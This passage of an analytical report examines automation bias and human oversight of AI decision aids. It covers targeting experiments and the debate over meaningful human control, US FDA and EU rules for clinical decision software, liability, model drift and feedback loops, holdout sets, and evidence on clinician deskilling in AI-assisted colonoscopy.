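Experiments on lethal decisions have mostly used members of the public. The largest is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the UK, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it more often if the researchers had told them the adviser was extensively tested.

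People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least experience leaned slightly towards rejecting AI advice, and the bias levelled off among those with the most experience. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Everyone judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. Half of the conditions that included advice gave the wrong answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide:

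| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that chance | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The 18.2% and 8.3% figures are a better guide to what happens when an officer receives bad advice, and are also adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI.

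Even these figures understate how often people gave up a correct answer. With only two possible answers, wrong advice matches the answer of anyone who made a mistake, so that person has no reason to switch. If participants were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, the AI's wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in about 52% of cases for the public and 77% for the cadets. In those cases, the public would have abandoned their correct answer roughly 35% of the time, and the cadets about 11%. This is a rough estimate, because the time limits may have changed participants' accuracy, but it suggests the cadets' advantage was larger than the published percentages imply.

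It's less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets' greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap, since AI background had no significant effect in the statistical model. The public participants also scored barely better than chance in practice, and someone who is guessing may reasonably take advice from a supposedly tested AI. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before chatbots became widespread.

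The cadets switched answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). For the young members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, without explaining the difference.) The cadets' response is encouraging for militaries that tell their officers the truth about a tool. But the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label and hadn't become better at spotting errors.

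Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that training may reduce automation bias without reducing distrust. The counts don't support this conclusion. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180. They had AI advice in about 44% of these, which roughly matches the 516 rounds in the analysis. The advice would have been correct in about half of those, or 258 rounds. The researchers counted 229 of these as rejections, apparently because the cadet didn't switch answers. But most cadets would have been right to begin with, so they had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. The 45% therefore probably includes many cadets who kept a correct answer.

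People may defer more when they can't check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues briefly showed participants images and asked them to judge whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Unlike the cadets, who had a guide in front of them, these participants had only their memory of an image. An officer looking at a name on a list, with no time to open the file, is probably closer to their situation than to the cadets'.

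These participants' decisions could not kill anyone, and people might be more careful when the consequences are real. The aircraft experiment also left out errors of omission, the kind that officials described at Minab, because participants without advice had no second chance to answer.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Defenders of AI targeting argue that it is faster and more precise, and that people still decide. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators. Speed matters because a force that takes hours to decide may lose track of an enemy missile launcher before it can attack, or hit a place the enemy has since left. People have also killed civilians when software was right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's software had correctly identified the aircraft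 as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

These are serious arguments, but the claim about precision depends on choosing the right target. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab may have landed very close to where they were aimed. A more precise weapon reduces harm to people near a correctly chosen target, but it doesn't protect people inside a building that was targeted by mistake.

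Critics say that human approval is not control if the person lacks the time or information to refuse. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Legal scholars cited in Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* also say that speed leaves little room for judgement. Hehir objects that because the law weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage one strike at a time, a force could kill thousands of civilians in a day through strikes that were each lawful.

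The War on the Rocks article calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. That is the average interval between strikes, and it would equal the time per decision only if one person made them all in sequence. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes per target, and staff can prepare many targets before a war begins. A force could settle the matter by publishing how long its officers spend on each target and how often they reject one, though the rejection rate would be hard to interpret. Officers who reject 1% of nominations may be approving a bad list without checking it or correctly approving a good one. To tell which, the force would have to plant errors in the list and see whether officers catch them.

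The UK government says its systems will have "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force.

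In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on British documents that used the phrase "human by exception". In ordinary engineering usage, this would mean that software acts on its own and involves a person only in unusual cases. Such a system would no longer be a decision aid in routine cases, and its safety would depend on how well the software recognised unusual ones. If a database listed a school as a barracks, for example, the software might treat the case as routine and not involve a person.

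Others accept that review will not return to its old pace and want to redesign it. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "red team" to look for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to attack each target. People would still decide questions that no rule can answer, such as whether to kill a commander who is quietly negotiating a ceasefire. The proposal would also require records good enough for investigators to reconstruct a mistake, as they did after a US strike in Kabul killed civilians in 2021.

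A red team could reduce the time officers spend looking for mistakes in a target list. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and a checking tool flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the rest. Officers would then have 116 flagged targets to examine, 18 of them real mistakes. At 30 minutes each, this would take 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. The tool would miss the other two wrong targets.

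The calculation depends on the checking tool making different mistakes from the tool that nominated the targets. If both use the same outdated database, the checking tool may approve all 20. It would need separate evidence, such as fresh satellite images, and someone would have to test it on known civilian sites that the database wrongly lists as military. Until it passed that test, officers would have to treat unflagged targets as unchecked.

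## What the law requires before use

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no accuracy standard for target lists. Medical regulators require evidence about some decision aids, but only if the software legally counts as a medical device. In the United States, that depends partly on whether a clinician could check the reasoning behind the advice.

### The four US criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives its reading of the exclusion. Software qualifies only if the developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

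1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

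The first criterion depends on the type of data. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but the continuous readings from a glucose sensor form a pattern. The FDA also treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration, so many of the scores that hospitals calculate from ward patients' vital signs are probably devices.

The third criterion covers only software that advises professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device, which seems sensible given how poorly members of the public did with chatbots in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. A general-purpose chatbot may still not count as a device, because the definition depends on what the maker intends the product for.

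The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians who the tool is for, what inputs it needs, how they built it and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also show which patient data are missing or doubtful. These recommendations aren't binding, and if a developer concludes that its software isn't a device, nobody at the FDA checks the information before the software goes on sale.

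A tool's legal status can therefore depend on how well its developer documents it. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software counts as a device because its developer hasn't properly disclosed which parts of the patient's record it uses, whether the test data were separate from the training data, or which factors led to the advice. With that information, it might fall outside device law. The rule encourages developers to disclose more, but it also allows a well-documented tool to reach clinicians without any outside check of its accuracy.

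### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington, a law firm, thinks the new text makes useful clarifications but does not fundamentally deregulate.

The main concession is to tools that give a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. As Covington points out, this seemed to require developers to provide a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device requirements in such cases, provided the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's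 symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, says that software giving a single recommendation is potentially "non-device". That goes too far, because the FDA still considers a specific output to fail the third criterion and has only chosen not to act. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency could withdraw this leniency. The FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so developers have to judge for themselves when only one option qualifies.

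Some evidence supports dropping the demand for a list. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians did no worse with a single recommendation than with several options. Radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues followed a wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list of five, so a list evidently doesn't guarantee that users consider the alternatives.

The FDA also deleted a sentence from 2022 that had put risk scores for a specific disease on the device side. The new guidance has examples of scores on both sides of the line:

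| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk over the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

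A score that predicts death within 30 days is a borderline case. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that the FDA hasn't said how far ahead a score must predict to avoid review.

The FDA has moved automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of the third criterion to the fourth. Law firms disagree about how the FDA now treats them. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) says that their removal from the third criterion gives developers more freedom. But the FDA still holds that clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion.

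The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley objects that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper for this, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The paper's age matters less now that randomised experiments have shown doctors being misled by bad advice. But those experiments didn't compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so the claim about urgency is plausible but largely untested in medicine.

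### A sepsis alarm, an LLM and an image reader

The criteria give clear answers for two of these tools and an uncertain one for the third:

| Criterion | Sepsis alarm | LLM that critiques a treatment plan | Image reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, unless it analyses repeated readings | Met if it reads only notes and single results | Fails |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Depends on its sources | Fails |
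| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails | Probably met | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis |
| 4. Independent review | Fails | Doubtful | Makes no difference |
| Result | Device | Uncertain | Device |

The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, because such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. On a plain reading, this covers the Epic alarm. The new leniency towards single recommendations doesn't exempt the alarm, because it also fails the fourth criterion.

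Software that analyses medical images is a device, however well its output is explained. This includes software that distinguishes types of stroke on a scan, and even software that only lists possible diagnoses. The FDA is more lenient with software that drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as it never analyses the image. An electrocardiogram also counts as a pattern, so the Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert that reduced deaths would be a device in the United States.

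The LLM is harder to classify. Suppose a US clinic installs a tool like AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes and comments on possible problems. The FDA expects the medical information behind the advice to come from sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, but an LLM is also trained on much other text. The fourth criterion is a bigger obstacle, because an LLM can write a fluent reason for its advice that may not describe how it arrived at that advice. A developer who builds on another company's model may also know little about its training data.

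Small design choices could decide whether software counts as a regulated medical device. If it compares a plan for chronic kidney disease with a named guideline and shows which of the patient's data it used, it resembles one of the FDA's examples of unregulated software. If it draws on its general training to criticise drug doses in septic shock, it is almost certainly a device. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI tools could meet the criteria, so developers must guess about most cases in between. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

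### What a device has to prove

The evidence the FDA requires depends on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on sale. For most moderate-risk devices, the developer applies for 510(k) clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If there is no such product, the developer can ask the FDA to create a new category, with rules that later products must also meet. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that this software is now in Class II, the moderate-risk group. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

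510(k) clearance for AI tools is often based on accuracy measured on old records or images, so a hospital that buys a cleared sepsis alarm still has to test it locally and with its own staff.

Until January 2026, developers could also consult *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, guidance that the FDA adopted in 2017 from an international group of regulators. It described three kinds of evidence. For a sepsis score, the developer would show that what the score measures is associated with sepsis, that the software calculates the score correctly, and that the result identifies septic patients in the population the hospital will use it for.

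The FDA withdrew this guidance on 7 January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness* says that the FDA gave no reason at the time, and that the document had never changed what developers had to submit. The withdrawal therefore had little legal effect, but developers lost an official explanation of what good evidence looks like. techinhsr, in *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, criticises the agency for offering neither a comment period nor a replacement. The FDA's guidance of 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among its existing policies and links to the international regulators' copy.

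The FDA is considering a different approach for LLMs and other generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Developers would first test a tool's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, much as medical schools examine students, and then confirm that it works in real or realistic practice. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible evidence for the second stage, from old patient records through silent running to prospective studies.

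Much would depend on how demanding that second stage was, because Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well people did when using it. The proposal is also far from becoming law. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says it would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The European route

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a patient's disease. Unlike under the fourth US criterion, it doesn't matter whether a doctor can review the software's reasoning. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or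 irreversible harm.

A sepsis alarm would therefore be in Class IIb or III. For devices in Class IIa or higher, an independent organisation called a notified body must review the developer's evidence, including a clinical evaluation. The LLM that might avoid review in the United States would need a notified body's review in the EU.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching ambulances or triages emergency patients. The cardiac-arrest software in Copenhagen analyses emergency calls, so it would probably belong to this group. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and achieve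 an appropriate level of accuracy.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Another article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

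This is more explicit than US law, but awareness is a weak standard. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on LLMs and still scored lower when the advice contained errors. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of bad recommendations a user should catch, so a company could satisfy much of it with clear instructions and a stop button.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates still stood in October 2026:

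| Type of system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists | Triage of emergency calls or patients | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law | Sepsis alarm sold as a medical device | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical-device law applies in the meantime. Most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will fall under the Act only if the developer later significantly changes their design, so hospitals could run some older tools for years without the Act's protections.

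The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a targeting aid. If a police force used the same software to dispatch emergency crews, that use could be high-risk under the Act.

### Can the law rely on a clinician's review?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay harms patients too, because they go without a tool that works while a regulator reviews it. According to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026), Makary promised not to obstruct tools that doctors find useful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access and discourage investment.

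King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) argued that the FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that Congress never wrote. None of the statute's four criteria mentions urgent decisions. But the FDA's position on them is a reasonable inference from the fourth criterion, because a nurse can't review the basis for an alarm if she has no time to read it.

Critics doubt that review works even when there is time. Docnotes' *clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, accepts that clinicians should understand a recommendation but expects the quality of explanations to vary. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally welcome lighter regulation of low-risk software, ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

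The experiments support the critics on the main point. Heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, and the physicians at Imperial College did not clearly spend more time on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They still stopped most of the unsafe doses, but they seem to have relied more on their own knowledge of extreme doses than on the software's explanations, and that knowledge would be less help in recognising a subtler error. The fourth criterion requires only that the developer intends to make review possible. Nobody has to show that clinicians do the review or catch mistakes.

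The value of a review before use depends on how long a faulty tool would otherwise stay in use. Suppose a good tool would save 10 lives a year, a faulty one would cause 10 deaths a year, and a one-year review would always detect the fault. Reviewing a good tool delays it by a year, so 10 people die whom it would have saved. If hospitals would take a year to discover a fault without a review, the review saves lives overall only when more than half of new tools are faulty. If they would take five years, a faulty tool would cause 50 deaths, and the review saves lives overall when more than one new tool in six is faulty (50 × 1/6 = 10 × 5/6).

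Discovery can be slow. Epic's first sepsis model was already in wide use when Wong and colleagues published their results.

Some proposals fall between full device regulation and none. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely.

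A more modest step would be to test the assumption behind the fourth criterion. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets that criterion. If these tests included planted errors, the FDA could see how often clinicians notice bad advice when given the explanation for it. If clinicians missed most of the errors, the developer would have trouble claiming that they don't rely primarily on the software.

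### Who is liable for wrong advice

Malpractice law also leaves most of the responsibility with the clinician. US courts generally ask whether she acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, and using software doesn't excuse her from that standard. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, but ordinary negligence principles would probably lead to these results if a patient came to harm:

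| What the clinician did | Her likely position |
|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice that departed from accepted practice | Serious risk of liability |
| Followed wrong advice that matched accepted practice | Usually a good defence |
| Rejected wrong advice and followed accepted practice | Usually a good defence |
| Rejected correct advice that matched accepted practice | Serious risk of liability |
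| Rejected correct advice that departed from accepted practice | Usually a good defence |

The safest course for the clinician is therefore to do what her colleagues do, whatever the software recommends. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from following a tool like the AI Clinician, whose developers wanted to improve on usual treatment. An alarm adds another risk, because if she dismisses it, the record will show that she did. She may order tests for a patient she believes is healthy, mainly to protect herself.

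Raees and Papangelis found that people are less likely to accept bad advice when mistakes have consequences for them, so personal liability may make clinicians check advice more carefully. But a nurse may still miss an error because she lacks time to check or because the error isn't visible on the screen. Hospitals can also be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own decisions, such as choosing a tool without testing it or setting a careless alarm threshold.

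A patient who sues the developer faces other obstacles. US courts have long disagreed over whether software is a product or a service under product liability law. FDA regulation helps define a decision aid as a product, so a tool outside device law may be both less closely reviewed and harder to sue over. At the other extreme, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, though the less demanding 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. In any of these cases, the developer can argue that the clinician made the final decision, and can point to the same labelling in which it invited her to review the advice independently.

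The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mainly on national law.

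## Keeping a tool safe after it goes live

Regulators and hospitals can test a tool only on past patients, and its accuracy may change once staff use it on new ones. Checking has to continue after launch, but this is hard because the tool changes both patients' outcomes and the people who use it.

### Why validation expires

Drift is a change over time in the patients or the data that makes a tool's predictions less accurate. A hospital might open a cancer centre and admit sicker people, a laboratory might buy an analyser that reads slightly higher, or nurses might start recording breathing rates more often. The developer may release a new version of the model. The definition of a disease can also change, as it did for sepsis in 2016. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

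Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, measured drift in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses. It estimates a veteran's risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla and colleagues calculated scores for more than five million veterans a year and counted the top 10% as high-risk:

| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
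|---|---:|---:|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Veterans who went to hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Specificity | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The drop in specificity amounts to 18,288 extra false positives in the final year, an increase of about 4%. There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so most of the change came with the pandemic.

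The model identified high-risk veterans about as well in 2020 as in 2016. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged veterans who went to hospital or died, fell mainly because those outcomes became less common. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the lower base rate alone would have reduced PPV to about 15%. Calibration also got worse, since the model still predicted an average risk of 3.7%. Scaling every prediction down would correct that, but the same people would still be in the top 10%. To raise PPV, the health service would also have to flag a smaller share of veterans.

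A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would miss the kind of drift reported in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model's AUROC was 0.860 in the training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further improvement.

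Not every model gets worse over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found stable AUROCs, including for sepsis, over several years at two hospitals. But the researchers evaluated the predictions at the end of each patient's stay, when the record may already show signs of treatment, so they could have missed a decline in the quality of early warnings.

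### How a useful alarm spoils its own record

A tool can also appear to become less accurate because treatment prevents some of the cases it correctly predicted. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The tool flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those. The hospital then records 60 cases, of which the tool flagged 40 and missed 20. Measured sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%, although the tool flagged 80% of the patients who needed early treatment.

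If *s* is the true sensitivity and *e* is the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents, then:

measured sensitivity = s × (1 − e) ÷ (1 − s × e)

The tool appears less accurate as treatment becomes more effective. If treatment prevented 90% of the flagged cases, the hospital would record 28 cases, only 8 of them flagged, and measured sensitivity would be 29%. Treatment also lowers measured PPV. With 160 false alarms, the original tool's true PPV is 80 out of 240 (33%), but if treatment prevented 40 of the 80 flagged cases, the hospital would measure 40 out of 240 (17%). A manager who saw only the measured figures might switch off a tool that was preventing 40 cases of sepsis.

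Measuring accuracy only among untreated patients doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that most of these patients had a low predicted risk, so they aren't representative. The bias can also be in the opposite direction when alarms prompt extra blood cultures, as may have happened with the second Epic model.

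High measured accuracy can hide harm. If software predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) adds that a model which is well calibrated both before and after launch is not useful for treatment decisions. If 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% still fall ill after launch, acting on the score has not helped them.

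Retraining on the new records can make this measurement problem dangerous to patients. Suppose patients with a certain set of symptoms have a 40% risk of sepsis, and treatment after an alarm halves it. A model retrained on their records would estimate their risk at 20%. If the alarm threshold is 25%, the new version will stop flagging these patients, and their risk will return to 40%.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same danger with a score for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide which women should take aspirin to prevent the condition. A version retrained on women who took aspirin because of the score could dangerously underestimate the risk.

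### Withholding alerts at random

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients who get no score, so that developers can retrain the model on people whose treatment it didn't influence. A hospital could also have the software score this group without showing clinicians the results, then compare its predictions with the patients' outcomes.

Suppose a hospital system has 1,000 patients heading for sepsis and withholds alerts for 10% of them. The software flags about 80 of those 100 patients without alerting staff, so the hospital measures the correct sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. But alerts would have prevented about 40 cases of sepsis in the group, assuming staff wouldn't have noticed those patients unaided. A smaller holdout set would harm fewer people but give a less precise estimate.

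Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout set is often unethical, because everyone then depends on a score that is becoming less accurate. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of their approach grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for N patients. Eight times as many patients would raise the cost only about fourfold, so the method suits large health systems better than single hospitals.

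Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose which patients go without a model's score so that the model can be retrained on their data. Picking patients at random without asking them gives the best data but denies them a choice. Picking whole hospitals at random gives everyone in a hospital the same care but makes that care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues add that consent may not be enough to justify withholding a score if doing so could seriously harm the volunteers.

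The ethical objection to withholding alerts from a random holdout set of patients is strongest when a good trial has already shown that the alert saves lives. Few tools have that evidence. For the rest, nobody knows whether the patients without alerts are worse off, and the holdout set could help to find out because it also works as the control group in an outcome trial.

Hospitals can sometimes monitor a tool without randomising treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated different ways to monitor a model that predicts readmission to hospital. A method that ignored the model's effect on treatment was erratic, and in some simulations was among the slowest to detect a decline. Randomising treatment sped up detection only in some cases. A method that compared predicted with observed risks,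 separately for each treatment, worked about as well without randomisation as with it. However, it assumes that the data include every confounder, which nobody can check.

### Do clinicians lose their skills?

Staff may also come to depend on a tool, and may then perform worse when it breaks down or the hospital switches it off.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible growths on the video. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4%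 after (145 of 648).

Marcin Romańczyk, who ran the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. But the study did not randomise doctors or follow a group that never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion* therefore notes that a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm rather than adenomas, so only the changes are comparable with the Polish results:

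| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection rate with AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided detection rate after exposure to AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after vs before | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53–0.89 | 0.76–1.12 | 0.79–1.34 |

(The last group's odds ratio is close to 1 because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did few of the final colonoscopies, which raised the overall rate.)

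Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This is possible, but AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss of skill. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden such a loss.

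A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after doctors started using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved with experience over that time. Together, the studies make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but they don't show that routine use is harmless. Less is known about people who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

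The benefit of AI may also fade within a day. In an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, although the analysis did not measure fatigue directly.

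### Measuring the effects of repeated use

Most trials ignore such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating algorithm-assisted human decision-making over repeated algorithm exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use the tool. They propose measuring four effects. Here is an invented example of doctors' accuracy in the tenth week of a trial:

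| Doctors' experience of the tool | Correct decisions in week 10 |
|---|---:|
| Never had it | 70% |
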